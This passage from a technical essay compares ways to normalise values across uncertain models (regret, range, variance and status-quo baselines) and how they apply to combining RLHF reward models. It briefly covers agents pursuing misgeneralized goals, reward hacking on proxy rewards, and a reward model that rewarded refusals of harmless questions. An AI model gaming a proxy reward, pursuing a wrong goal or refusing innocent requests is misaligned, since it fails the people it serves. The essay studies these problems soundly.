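But weighted regret isn't dynamically consistent. Halpern and Leung illustrate this for ordinary regret with a diner who is allergic to either basil or MSG but doesn't know which. In advance, the plan with the lowest maximum regret is to choose a Chinese restaurant over an Italian one and order plain rice. Once the diner is there, the Italian restaurant is no longer an option and the maximum regret is 2 for stir-fry and 3 for rice, so the diner orders the stir-fry. An infra-Bayesian agent avoids such reversals by keeping the value of the other branches in its offsets.

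A newer version of infra-Bayesianism also works with losses, which the agent wants to keep low. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* evaluates each policy by its highest expected loss over a set of measures, each of which can have a total probability below 1. When losses are positive, scaling a measure down makes it less likely to determine that maximum.

### Telling a weight from a unit

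In all these theories, the hypotheses share one utility or return function, so any difference in the weighted value of a certain outcome must come from the weights and offsets. This is why the bettor's choices could reveal a confidence of 1/3.

If each model has its own reward function, a multiplier of 4 on V2 could mean that the decision-maker has a confidence of 0.25 in model 2, that someone has switched to units a quarter as large, or that the confidence is 0.5 and the units are half as large. All three produce the same table and the same choices, so we can't tell from either which one is true.

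The designer can keep units and weights apart by setting the units first and recording the weights separately. It then helps to ask what would change each number. More evidence should change a weight that reflects predictive success, but not a unit conversion such as the number of cents in a dollar. For example, if the passer-by reported that 991 cupcakes were intact, the weight of the ten-broken hypothesis would fall to 0.

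The probability of the evidence also determines how large the factor should be, which the confidence axioms don't. In the alarm example, scale factors in any ratio other than 0.5 to 0.01 could make the agent abandon the plan it preferred beforehand.

Even correct weights can't make up for mismatched units. If someone halves all of model 2's returns in the alarm example, its scale factor is still 0.01, because the probability of the alarm hasn't changed. Its offset falls to 0.297, since offsets are in the same units as returns. Stopping is then worth 0.75 under model 1 and 0.299 under model 2, while continuing is worth 0.4 and 0.301. The agent now continues instead of stopping, although each model's predictions and ranking of the two options are unchanged.

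## How can values without a common unit be normalised?

If nothing outside the models provides a common unit, a designer can try to build one from the values themselves. Designers usually pick one or two reference points within each model, such as the value of the best available policy, and express every other value relative to them.

In the running example, policy A has values of 10 and 2, B has 3 and 9, and C has 7 and 6. Every method below picks C, at least with the reference points used first. The methods can give different results when someone rescales a column, shifts it, or adds another policy.

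### Subtracting the value of the status quo

The simplest method scores each policy by its gain over carrying on as before. If π0 is the status quo policy, the gain under model m is

Vm(π) − Vm(π0).

This removes offsets but leaves scale factors in place.

Suppose the status quo is worth 2 under model 1 and 1 under model 2. The gains are then 8 and 1 for A, 1 and 8 for B, and 5 and 5 for C, so C has the largest worst-case gain, 5. If V2 is multiplied by c, the rule chooses B when c is below 0.2 and A when c is above 5.

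With zero fixed in this way, the status quo scores 0 if it is on the list, so the rule never picks a policy that is worse than the status quo under any model. Scale factors don't change this, because they never turn a loss into a gain. This is useful for a designer who wants a system to act only when the action isn't harmful under any plausible reward function.

With doing nothing as the baseline, the system may never act. If the set contains a reward function and its negative, every gain under one is a loss under the other, and no policy can score above 0. The baseline is also uncertain, because the value of doing nothing depends on what everyone else then does, which each model has to forecast. If the forecasts had been 0 and 5 instead of 2 and 1, the lowest gains would have been −3 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C, and B would have been chosen.

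### Minimax regret

Regret uses the best available policy as its reference point:

max over π′ of Vm(π′) − Vm(π).

The minimax regret rule picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

| Policy | Regret, model 1 | Regret, model 2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| B | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 |

C wins with a largest regret of 3. Offsets cancel again, but scale factors remain. Multiplying V2 by c makes the largest regret 7c for A, 7 for B, and the larger of 3 and 3c for C. The rule therefore picks A when c is below 3/7 and B when c is above 7/3, whereas maximin moved towards A when c was large. The direction differs because regrets are losses, so enlarging a model's regrets gives that model more influence, while enlarging its positive values under maximin gave it less. Switching from maximin to regret therefore does not solve the problem of units.

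Minimax regret requires comparable gains. Its practical appeal is that it limits how far the chosen policy can fall short of the best one. Regan and Boutilier apply it in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* to a user who can't state exact rewards, but whose answers narrow down the set of possible reward functions. If the chosen policy has a maximum regret of δ, no other policy can beat it by more than δ under any of those functions. Maximin scores a policy by its lowest value, even when no policy could have done better under the reward function that gives that value. Regret counts against a policy only when another policy would have done better under the same function.

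The system then asks questions to shrink the set, such as whether the reward for a given action in a given state is at least b. If b is halfway between the current bounds, either answer halves the interval. People find such numbers hard to judge, so Regan and Boutilier suggest rephrasing the question as a choice between a guaranteed outcome and a gamble.

These questions also give the rewards a common unit, because all the candidate functions describe one person's rewards within bounds that use one scale. Without such bounds, the set could include both a reward function and the same function multiplied by ten. Every regret under the second would be ten times as large, so the first would never affect the maximum.

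### Regret in a maze

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) experimentally compares regret with expected value as a training objective. It studies agents that stay competent in new situations but pursue the wrong goal. In one of its three grid worlds, a mouse earns +1 for reaching a piece of cheese. If the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner during training, running to the corner earns almost as much as running to the cheese, so the mouse may learn to go there regardless of where the cheese is. Each maze layout corresponds to a model here.

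Their first theorem shows why averaging can miss the error. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in a fraction α of the training mazes. A corner-seeking mouse loses at most 1 in each of those mazes, so its average loss is at most α. Training that stops within ε of the best possible average can therefore end with a corner-seeker whenever α is at most ε.

Regret training adds an adversary that looks for mazes where the mouse falls furthest short of the optimal return. The mouse can see which maze it is in, so some policy is optimal in every maze, and the lowest possible maximum regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in every maze, however rare the maze was in training.

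In the experiments, the share of telltale mazes ranged from 0.001% to 10%. Agents trained on a fixed random mix pursued the wrong goal until the share reached about 10% in two worlds and about 1% in the third. At a share of 1% in the corner world, all the regret-based methods produced agents that went for the cheese. The strongest method, which edited mazes and used their exact best returns, worked in all three worlds at every positive share that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried.

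The exact best return is rarely available outside a simple maze, so the practical version instead used the highest return the agent had ever achieved in a given maze. In the third environment, where the mouse collects keys to open chests, an agent was unlikely to achieve a high return in the telltale mazes. The regret estimates for those mazes were therefore too low, and the maze-editing method did worse than the random mix.

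A single true reward function scored every maze within a world, and in both cheese worlds it gave +1 for the cheese. A regret of 0.5 therefore meant the same thing in each maze, and the mazes needed no normalising against each other. Multiplying the rewards in one group of mazes by 100 would have made the adversary keep choosing that group because of trivial mistakes. The study is good evidence for using regret rather than expected value when values already share a unit, but it isn't evidence about how to find a common unit.

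Subtracting the best value is useful when some mazes have no solution, as was the case here. Every policy gets 0 in such a maze, so under maximin all policies would tie at 0 and the other mazes would stop mattering. The regret in an unsolvable maze is also 0, but the regret rule minimises the largest regret, so that maze doesn't affect the choice. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show more generally that maximin can produce the wrong goal when the best return in some situations is low.

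### Ratios to the best achievable value

Dividing by the best value removes the scale factor instead of the offset:

Vm(π) / max over π′ of Vm(π′).

Under model 1, the ratios are 1 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.7 for C. Under model 2, they are about 0.22, 1 and 0.67. C is chosen because its lowest ratio is the highest of the three, and it achieves at least two-thirds of the best possible value under either model. Computer scientists use the same idea, called the *competitive ratio*, to judge algorithms that must act before their full input is available.

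Weber (2022), in *Relatively robust decisions*, gives an example in which maximin, minimax regret and the ratio each pick a different action:

| Action | Payoffs in the three states | Lowest payoff | Largest regret | Lowest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12, 10, 8 | 8 | 88 | 1/12 |
| 2 | 7, 6, 32 | 6 | 64 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 96 | 1 | 11 | 1/12 |

Maximin picks action 1. Minimax regret picks action 3, because the third state has by far the largest payoffs and so the largest regrets. The ratio picks action 2, whose payoff in every state is at least a third of the best available, though it isn't the best in any.

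Ratios are meaningful only if the values have a meaningful zero. Adding 100 to V2 changes model 2's ratios to 0.94, 1 and 0.97. Model 2 then has almost no effect on the choice, and A is chosen with a lowest ratio of 0.94.

Weber deals with this by assuming a default decision whose utility is never negative, and setting its lowest utility to 0. It would be easier to subtract the lowest payoff in the whole table, which makes every number non-negative. But if a friend then suggested a new action with an even lower payoff, the decision-maker would have to subtract again, and the choice among the old actions could change. Weber therefore considers only actions that never do worse than zero. All the states in this framework share one utility scale, so one zero is enough. Models with separate offsets need a zero each, and the status quo can provide it:

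(Vm(π) − Vm(π0)) / (max over π′ of Vm(π′) − Vm(π0)).

This removes both the offset and the scale factor. If the status quo is again worth 2 and 1 under the two models, A scores 1 and 1/8, B scores 1/8 and 1, and C scores 5/8 under both.

Economists know this formula from bargaining. If two parties fail to agree, they get a default outcome. The *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* gives each party the same share of the largest gain it could hope for, and makes that share as large as possible. If each model is a party and the status quo is the default, C is this solution, even when the parties can agree to randomise.

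### Range normalisation

A designer who has no natural status quo can use the worst available policy as the zero:

(Vm(π) − min Vm) / (max Vm − min Vm).

The worst policy under each model now scores 0 and the best scores 1. In the example both ranges are 7, so A scores 1 and 0, B scores 0 and 1, and C scores 4/7 under both. C has the highest minimum score, 4/7, and changing either model's scale factor or offset doesn't affect that. C is again the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, this time with each model's worst value as the default.

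The rule is also a form of minimax regret. One minus the range-normalised value is the regret divided by the range, so maximising the lowest normalised value is the same as minimising the largest regret as a share of the range. C's regret is 3/7 of the range under each model.

*Normalising utility as willingness to pay* offers a way to interpret the unit. The range is how much someone would give up, in matters outside this decision, to take control back from an enemy who would choose the worst policy, and choose the best one instead. Normalising by the range treats that sacrifice as equally large under every model.

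*Intertheoretic utility comparison* questions why the worst policy should matter so much when nobody intends to follow it, but finds that range normalisation has the best formal properties of the five methods it compares. One commenter on the paper replies that behaviour shouldn't depend on such remote possibilities.

Range normalisation cannot choose between two policies when the models rank them differently. If A has the higher expected value under model 1 and B under model 2, each policy scores 1 under one model and 0 under the other, so their worst scores tie regardless of the size of the gaps. A third policy can score between 0 and 1, so the gaps can then affect the choice.

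### Two values are not enough

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, seem to rule out a method like this. They measure how well a candidate reward function fits an expert's observed behaviour by the expert's regret under that candidate, so a perfect fit scores 0.

In one example, an expert chooses a muffin over a cake and a bad soup. One candidate reward function assigns 0.99 to the muffin, 1 to the cake and −1 to the soup. Another assigns −1, −1 and 1. The expert's regret is 0.01 under the first and 2 under the second, which matches the intuition that the first is nearly right. But doubling the first candidate's rewards doubles the regret to 0.02, even though the preferences are the same. Dividing by the best value would remove this dependence on scale, but adding a constant to every reward would still change the result.

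They then ask whether any measure of suboptimality is independent of both, and answer that none is. Their condition is that a function f of two values, J1 and J2, should satisfy

f(aJ1 + b, aJ2 + b) = f(J1, J2)

for every positive a and every b. If J1 is larger than J2, subtracting J2 from both and dividing by J1 − J2 turns the pair into 1 and 0. The same procedure turns any other pair with J1 larger into 1 and 0 as well, so f has to give all of them the same number. It can report which value is larger, or that they are equal, and nothing else.

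The proof is correct, but its conclusion covers only measures that use two values, and range normalisation uses three. Under model 1, the best value is 10, the worst is 3 and C's is 7. Setting the best to 1 and the worst to 0 fixes both the zero point and the scale, so C's value becomes 4/7 whatever the original units were. In the muffin example, both candidates have a range of 2, so the expert's normalised regrets are 0.005 and 1, and doubling the rewards no longer changes them.

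Range normalisation escapes the dictatorship theorem in the same way, by letting the ranking of two policies depend on others.

Lazzati and colleagues keep the plain difference, partly because it is standard and easier to analyse. They warn that two candidates' scores are comparable only if their rewards have the same scale. They add that when rewards only represent preferences, calling a policy "within ε of optimal" has no fixed meaning, because shrinking the rewards enough brings any policy within ε.

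### Why STARC divides losses by the range

Research on comparing reward functions arrived at the range for a related reason. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, want a distance between two reward functions that is small only if optimising one instead of the other can't do much harm. Any such guarantee has to say what "much" means. They call a distance d *sound* if there is some constant U such that, whenever the second reward function ranks policy π2 at least as high as π1,

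V1(π1) − V1(π2) ≤ U × (max V1 − min V1) × d.

The left side is the loss under the first function. Its absolute size is uninformative because it depends on the scale of the rewards. EPIC, an earlier distance, had a similar guarantee that compared the loss with the overall size of the reward function. But a reward function can be large for reasons unrelated to the choice of policy. If every policy collects 1,000 on an unavoidable first step and the policies differ by at most 1 after that, a loss of 0.9 is tiny compared with the rewards, but comparing it with the range shows that it is 90% of the most that a poor choice could lose.

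The method first removes differences that don't affect the ranking of policies, such as potential shaping, then divides by a measure of size, which can be the range, and finally takes a distance. This distance is 0 exactly when two reward functions rank all policies the same way, and it gives both lower and upper bounds on the worst loss as a share of the range. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. The correlation with actual regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for the STARC version closest to EPIC.

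All distances with these guarantees agree up to constant factors, which is enough for judging whether two reward functions are close. But a constant factor can change the choice when we take a minimum across models, as when a factor of 4 moved it from C to A.

STARC justifies comparing a loss with the range of the same reward function. To say that losing 3/7 of one function's range is as bad as losing 3/7 of another's, a designer also has to assume that the two full ranges matter equally, which doesn't follow from the formula.

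### Using the mean and the spread

Instead of the two extremes, a designer can use all the available policies. The literature on moral uncertainty has two main versions. *Variance normalisation* scores a policy by

(Vm(π) − mean of Vm) / standard deviation of Vm,

and *mean-to-maximum normalisation* by

(Vm(π) − mean of Vm) / (max Vm − mean of Vm).

Both normalisations remove scale factors and offsets. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* adds up the normalised values, so it only has to fix their scale. Choosing by the minimum also requires fixing a zero point, and the mean is the natural choice.

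With A, B and C equally weighted, the mean is 20/3 under the first model and 17/3 under the second, and the standard deviation is about 2.87 under both. The lowest scores for A, B and C across the two models are −1.28, −1.28 and 0.12 with variance normalisation, and −1.1, −1.1 and 0.1 with mean-to-maximum normalisation. Choosing the option with the highest worst score therefore selects C with either method.

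Mean-to-maximum normalisation standardises the distance between what a random policy would achieve and the best the agent can achieve. This is appealing because the agent's job is to move the outcome from the first to the second. Variance normalisation is also somewhat resistant to people misreporting their utilities to gain influence, though this matters less when the utilities belong to hypotheses that nobody is bargaining over.

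Both need a probability distribution over policies, and there is rarely a good reason to choose one distribution over another. *Best utility normalisation method to date?* gives several examples. If an agent acts by typing commands, a random typist would produce "A" more often than a longer command, but it seems odd to give "A" more weight for that reason. If one option leads to twenty later choices and another to none, it is unclear whether to count 21 equal options or two.

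Duplicate options cause a similar problem. If A is listed three times, perhaps under slightly different descriptions, the means move towards A's values. C's lowest mean-to-maximum score then falls to −0.5, below A's −0.46, so A is chosen. Variance normalisation takes more copies to change the choice, but it also picks A when A is listed five times. Copies don't affect range normalisation because they never change the best or worst value.

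Variance normalisation has another weakness that the other two methods avoid. If the agent will see an irrelevant signal, such as the colour of the ink on a form, before a choice that matters mostly under model 1, it can plan a different action for each colour. Most of these plans mix good and bad actions, so their values under model 1 cluster around the mean and the standard deviation falls. Model 1's scale factor therefore rises, even though the mean, best and worst values do not change.

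One way to avoid counting policies is to replace the random policy with a *random dictator*, which picks a model at random and follows the best policy for it. If both models are equally likely to be picked, it follows A half the time and B half the time, so its value is 6.5 under model 1 and 5.5 under model 2. When these values are set to 0 and the best values to 1, each policy's lowest score across the two models is −1 for A, −1 for B and 0.14 for C. Adding copies of a policy doesn't change these scores, and the baseline includes only policies that are best under at least one model.

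But now the number of models matters. If model 1 has a 90% chance of being picked, the random dictator is worth 9.3 under model 1, which is 0.7 below the best, and 2.7 under model 2, which is 6.3 below the best. Dividing by those gaps makes model 1's scale factor nine times model 2's. In a sum that also weights the models by probability, model 1 gets 81 times model 2's weight instead of nine times, which the post describes as double counting. The post mentions some obvious fixes, but they all have problems with continuity, so a tiny change in the inputs can make the result jump.

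The maximin rule is affected too, even without weights. C now scores −3.3 under model 1, and A wins with a lowest score of −0.11. Listing nine copies of model 1 and one of model 2 has the same effect. Duplicate models don't affect plain maximin, so this fix loses one of the rule's better features.

### Adding a policy that nobody would choose

Suppose there is a fourth policy, D, with values of −25 and 1. It is worse than A, B and C under both models, so no sensible rule would choose it. But with some normalisation methods, including D changes which of the other three is chosen.

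| Method | Lowest scores of A, B, C without D | Choice | Lowest scores of A, B, C with D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain over status quo (2, 1) | 1, 1, 5 | C | Same | C |
| Ratio to best | 0.22, 0.3, 0.67 | C | Same | C |
| Range | 0, 0, 0.57 | C | 0.125, 0.8, 0.625 | B |
| Mean to maximum | −1.1, −1.1, 0.1 | C | −0.56, 0.38, 0.33 | B |
| Variance | −1.28, −1.28, 0.12 | C | −0.78, 0.31, 0.47 | C |
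| Random dictator | −1, −1, 0.14 | C | Same | C |

This is *menu dependence*, meaning that whether B ranks above C depends on which other options are available. Adding D widens model 1's range from 7 to 35, but model 2's only from 7 to 8. A, B and C then all score at least 0.8 under model 1, so the differences between them come mostly from model 2, where B scores higher than C.

Variance normalisation passes this test only because D isn't bad enough. If D's value under model 1 were −100 instead of −25, B's lowest score would be 0.50 and C's would be 0.47, so B would win under variance normalisation too.

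D doesn't affect minimax regret, because it doesn't have the highest value under either model. Adding a policy that has the highest value under one of the models can change the choice. For example, a policy E with values of 16 under model 1 and −5 under model 2 raises the best value under model 1 to 16. The largest regrets become 7 for A, 13 for B, 9 for C and 14 for E, so the choice moves from C to A, even though E ranks last. The choice by ratio is still C, but it would be A if E were worth 40 under model 1.

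One fix is to remove, before normalising, every policy that another policy beats under all the models. This removes D, but it wouldn't remove a policy worth −25 under model 1 and 9.1 under model 2, because that policy is the best available under model 2. Adding it also makes range normalisation pick B. Weber's condition excludes any action whose utility is below zero in some state. If zero is set at the status quo under each model, this condition removes both D and the second policy. The worst value then depends much less on which policies are listed, but the designer needs a status quo after all.

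Someone might also accept menu dependence. When values have no common unit, the available options may be the only evidence about what is at stake under each model, in which case a new option adds evidence. This defence is more convincing for E than for D. E shows that a higher value is achievable under model 1 than anyone thought, while D shows only that a terrible mistake is possible.

Normalising by range is harder to defend when the list of options shrinks over time. A decision-maker who normalises by range while D is available will plan to follow B. Once D is no longer possible, normalising again favours C, even though nobody has learned anything about B or C. Keeping the original scale factors prevents the switch but can cause other problems. A commenter on *Best utility normalisation method to date?* imagines normalising total utilitarianism while unsure how large the universe is. If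 the universe turns out to be much larger than expected, an agent using the old scale factor will devote almost all its effort to that theory, and if it turns out smaller, almost none.

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) points out that guarantees also depend on the list of policies, since a regret bound for one set doesn't generally hold for another. It aims to combine several stakeholders' utilities and reuse them as the available policies change, so it learns each person's weights on the criteria. It gives every weight vector a length of 1, which fixes the scale without referring to any list of policies. The scale then depends on how the criteria are measured, so recording waiting times in days instead of months could change it.

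### Models that barely distinguish the policies

Range normalisation gives every model the same distance between its best and worst values, even when the choice hardly matters under that model. Suppose V2 were 5.0000 for A, 5.0007 for B and 5.0004 for C. The normalised values would still be 0, 1 and 4/7, so the rule would still pick C. Compared with A, C is worse by 3 under model 1 and better by 0.0004 under model 2.

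Whether range normalisation is wrong to ignore the size of a difference depends on what the numbers mean. Without a common unit, a difference of 0.0004 under model 2 isn't small compared with 3 under model 1, so it is right to ignore the apparent size. But the difference can still be small on model 2's own scale. If that scale runs from 0 for a ruined factory to 10 for a perfect one, all three policies lie within a ten-thousandth of its span. This is true in any units, and range normalisation discards it. Anchoring the scale to the two factory outcomes would preserve this information, but it requires finding outcomes that mean the same under every model.

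If a model gives every policy the same expected value, the formula fails because it divides by zero. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* leaves such utility functions out, on the grounds that no policy can affect them. If model 2 were left out for this reason, the choice would depend on model 1 alone and would be A. Model 2 therefore has full influence when its values for the policies differ by 0.0007, but none when they are equal. If the values are estimates, such a small difference could easily be error, and normalising would give that error as much weight as the real differences between policies in model 1.

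### Finding the best and worst values

With three policies, the reference points are easy to read off, but in a realistic problem a designer has to search for them. Finding the best value under one model is an ordinary planning problem, and finding the worst is the same problem with the sign of the rewards reversed. Range normalisation therefore requires solving two planning problems per model before choosing a policy.

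Regret is harder to compute when the models form a continuous set. Regan and Boutilier have to find the reward function and rival policy that together maximise a policy's regret. Their exact method uses a yes-or-no variable for every pair of state and action, so it becomes slow as the problem grows. Allowing fractional values is faster and worked well in practice, but it can underestimate the maximum regret. Sometimes the problem can be split into easier parts. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a language model can choose its response to each prompt separately, and the uncertainty about rewards is also separate for each prompt, so the worst-case regret is the average of the worst-case regrets for the individual prompts.

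Sampling is the usual alternative in large environments. A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* prefers variance normalisation because a sample of policies gives a reasonable estimate of a standard deviation but may miss the best and worst policies. Estimates of size and distance can still be poor. Skalse and colleagues tested theirs on a simulated robot arm, using two reward functions that differ only by potential shaping and so have a true distance of 0. The estimate was about 0.90, compared with 1.71 for a reward function and its opposite. They attribute this error to summing absolute values, which makes all the noise positive. The estimates still ranked the reward functions in the expected order, but the maximin rule uses the sizes of the normalised values, and an error in one model's scale factor has the same effect as a change of units.

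## What happens when learned reward models are combined by their minimum?

Developers of language models often can't write down what makes a response good, so they train a reward model on people's choices between responses, then train the language model to get high scores from it. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). When people disagree, developers can train several reward models and have the language model raise whichever average score is lowest. The language model is the policy, and each reward model takes the place of a model of the environment in the earlier examples.

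A reward model's scores have no natural unit. The choices between responses that it is trained on don't determine its offset, and its scale depends on how noisy the annotators' judgements were.

### One reward model for each group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, use one reward model for each group of annotators. The language model is trained to maximise

min over u of [ average reward from ru ] − β × KL(π, πref).

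Here ru is group u's reward model, and πref is the language model before this training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the new model's responses differ from πref's. β sets the size of the penalty for this difference.

A single reward model fits an average of the groups' preferences, weighted by how much data each group supplies. When one group outnumbered the other by ten to one, such a model predicted 71.6% of the majority's choices but only 42% of the minority's, which is worse than random guessing.

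Developers don't need to know which group each annotator belongs to. The method assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains each reward model on its own annotators, and repeats. With 60 annotators simulated by GPT-4, it had put every annotator in the right group after four rounds. It then trains the language model by alternating between finding the group with the lowest average reward and updating the language model to raise that group's reward.

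Chakraborty and colleagues tested this on three pairs of groups with conflicting preferences. GPT-4 compared the trained models' responses with the original model's on 50 prompts:

| Pair of groups | Win rates with the minimum | Win rates with one reward model, 10:1 data |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | 57.5%, 60.0% | 55.1%, 45.1% |
| P2 | 54.5%, 56.0% | 54.0%, 46.0% |
| P3 | 57.8%, 55.6% | 56.0%, 45.0% |

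The advantage was smaller when the single reward model had equal data from both groups. For the first pair, its win rates were then 56.0% and 52.0%.

Neither the objective nor the two published algorithms put the groups' rewards on a common scale. Suppose someone adds 5 to every score from the second group's reward model. Its predictions stay the same, and so does the assignment of annotators, because both depend only on differences between scores. But the second group's average reward rises by 5. If that keeps it above the first group's average, training will never select the second group.

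Both groups' win rates were above 50% in these experiments, so neither group seems to have lost out completely. This may be because the two reward models happened to give scores in similar ranges.

The penalty also makes the choice depend on the overall scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the choice as dividing β by ten, so the language model moves further from where it started.

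### Removing the offsets

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, call normalisation "particularly crucial" when training on the minimum. If one reward model gives every response a lower score than the others do, the best policy depends largely on that reward model. They therefore replace each reward r with

r − β log(average of exp(r/β) under πref),

where the average is over the responses that the original language model might give to the same prompt. This subtracts one number from all the scores for a prompt, so it removes any offset, even one that varies between prompts.

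By a standard result, the subtracted number is the highest value that any policy can achieve on that prompt for the average reward minus the KL penalty. Subtracting it from a policy's own value gives the negative of the policy's regret. Maximising the lowest normalised value is therefore a form of minimax regret, which removes offsets but still requires gains to be comparable across reward models.

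Wang and colleagues describe the operation as projecting the rewards onto a shared scale. In support, they state in Proposition 3.2 that, for any two reward models and any prompt, some response's normalised score under the second model lies between the lowest and highest normalised scores under the first.

One reward model's normalised scores can all lie outside the range of another's. Suppose β is 1 and the original language model gives two responses with equal probability. A reward model that scores both responses equally has a normalised score of 0 for both, while one that scores them 1 and 0 has normalised scores of 0.38 and −0.62. The proof shows only that one model's normalised scores can't all be below the other's lowest or all above its highest, because the average of exp(normalised reward/β) under the original language model is always 1.

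The fixed average also rules out the case that worried Wang and colleagues, in which one reward model scores every response lower than another does. Its average normalised score would then be lower too, but both averages must be 1. But normalising doesn't give the reward models a common unit. For example, suppose the first reward model scores the two responses 1 and 0, and the second scores them 0 and 1. The table shows how often the best policy gives the first response.

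| Change to the second reward model | Minimum of raw rewards | Minimum after normalising |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Add 10 | 73% | 50% |
| Multiply by 4 | 73% | 26% |
| Multiply by 100 | 73% | 1% |

Normalising cancels the added 10, but multiplying still changes the policy, now in the opposite direction. With raw rewards, when the second model's rewards are large, they no longer supply the minimum, so the first model alone determines the policy. After normalising, the second model's regrets are large, so it determines the policy almost entirely.

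### What the MPO experiments compare

With these normalised rewards, the best policy is a weighted combination of language models, each optimised for one objective. The probability of a response is proportional to the product of its probabilities under those models, each raised to the power of that model's weight. MPO finds the weights that solve the max-min problem, so it can combine existing models without further reinforcement learning. The scale of each reward still matters, because it affects how much the corresponding model differs from the original.

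Wang and colleagues ran a small test on film reviews with two objectives, positive sentiment and brevity. The method gave sentiment a weight of 0.386 and scored better on the max-min objective than any of the six evenly spaced weights from 0 to 1 that they also tried.

A larger test used Qwen 2.5-7B and three objectives. Its MaxMin-RLHF baseline used three publicly available reward models and standardised each one's scores by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Another baseline, Reward Soups, gave equal weight to language models trained on each objective. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 compared the responses with the original model's. The win rates exclude ties.

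| β | Method | Helpful | Harmless | Humorous | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | MPO | 46.3% | 53.1% | 54.1% | 46.3% |
| 0.1 | MaxMin-RLHF | 44.6% | 56.1% | 51.4% | 44.6% |
| 0.1 | Reward Soups | 44.8% | 59.4% | 56.4% | 44.8% |
| 0.5 | MPO | 54.9% | 53.1% | 57.1% | 53.1% |
| 0.5 | MaxMin-RLHF | 46.1% | 53.8% | 54.8% | 46.1% |
| 0.5 | Reward Soups | 51.9% | 53.7% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

MPO had the highest minimum win rate in both settings. With the weaker penalty, its lead was only 1.5 percentage points, and all three methods were less helpful than the original language model.

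These results don't show how much normalisation helped. MPO and the MaxMin-RLHF baseline differ in training method and source of reward as well as in normalisation, and neither ran without normalisation. The ablation study doesn't isolate the effect of reward scale either. It removed one objective at a time and, as expected, performance on the missing objective fell below the original language model's.

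With the weaker penalty, the humorous model's weight was close to zero. Wang and colleagues point out that the harmless model already scored well on humour, which could explain the low weight. A small reward scale could have the same effect, because it produces small regrets.

### Scoring a response against its batch

Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, take the worst case over the weights on the objectives. Their method, MAESTRO, trains one language model to follow weights given in the prompt, such as 80% harmless and 20% helpful. During training, an adversary shifts the distribution of weights towards those where the model's weighted reward is currently lowest.

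The language model's responses change with the weights, so the adversary's worst case can be a mixture of objectives. If the responses didn't change, the worst case would put all the weight on the objective with the lowest average reward, as in MaxMin-RLHF. In the experiments, the weighted reward was much lower near equal weights than when all the weight was on one objective.

An objective with numerically larger rewards would dominate the adversary's updates. To prevent this, Lee and colleagues replace each reward r with the average, over the other responses in the batch, of

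1 / (1 + exp(−τ(r − r′))),

where r′ is the other response's reward. When τ is 1, their usual setting, this is the Bradley–Terry probability that the response would beat another one picked at random from the batch.

Three responses are enough to show how the score depends on scale when τ is 1:

| Rewards | Scores |
|---|---|
| 0, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.45, 0.49, 0.56 |
| 0, 1, 3 | 0.16, 0.43, 0.92 |
| 0, 10, 30 | 0.00, 0.50, 1.00 |

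Adding a constant to all the rewards doesn't change the scores. When the differences between rewards are small, the scores are roughly proportional to them, so they still depend on the rewards' scale. When the differences are large, each score approaches the response's rank, which is the share of other responses it beats. Raising τ has the same effect as scaling up the rewards. In the limit, any increasing transformation of the rewards leaves the scores unchanged.

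These scores can't replace the rewards in MaxMin-RLHF. For any two responses, the chances that each beats the other add up to 1, so the average score in a batch is always 1/2 and every reward model would tie. The scores can show which weights led to relatively poor responses, but not which objective the language model serves worst overall.

A win rate against a fixed language model avoids this problem. It too depends only on which response is better, but it can rise or fall as the policy changes. However, it ignores how much better each response is, so 55% win rates for harmlessness and humour may not matter equally.

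Lee and colleagues compared their batch scores with min-max normalisation, which rescales each reward to run from 0 to 1 using its known lowest and highest values. They plotted the rewards each version achieved as the weights varied, for harmlessness against helpfulness and for humour against helpfulness. Averaged over five training runs, the two curves were close for both pairs. Changing τ from 0.5 to 5 also made little difference. They conclude that the batch scores are useful for avoiding the need to know reward ranges in advance rather than for improving results.

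This comparison is between two ways of normalising the adversary's feedback, and neither version used raw rewards for the adversary. In both versions, the language model trained on the raw weighted sum.

MAESTRO's lowest weighted reward was higher than any other method's in two of the three main comparisons. It was 0.76 for harmlessness and helpfulness, compared with 0.41 for the next best method, and 1.08 for humour and helpfulness, compared with 0.67. In the third, a summarisation task, MAESTRO scored −0.28, below the best method's −0.18. These figures are in the reward models' own units, so rescaling one reward model could change which weights give the lowest reward.

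Normalising also can't correct a reward model that ranks responses badly. In one dataset, the harmlessness reward model used in training gave positive scores to refusals of innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. A second harmlessness reward model gave the same refusals negative scores.

### Giving every reward the same mean and spread

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) use the minimum to guard against *reward hacking*, in which an agent scores well on an imperfect proxy reward but does badly on the true one. They assume the true reward has a known correlation with the proxy on the behaviour of a reference policy. The agent then maximises its lowest value over all reward functions with that correlation.

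Every function in this set must have the same mean M and standard deviation V under the reference policy. Liu and colleagues set these to 0 and 1, and prove that other values would give the same best policy, because changing M and V applies one offset and one scale factor to the whole set.

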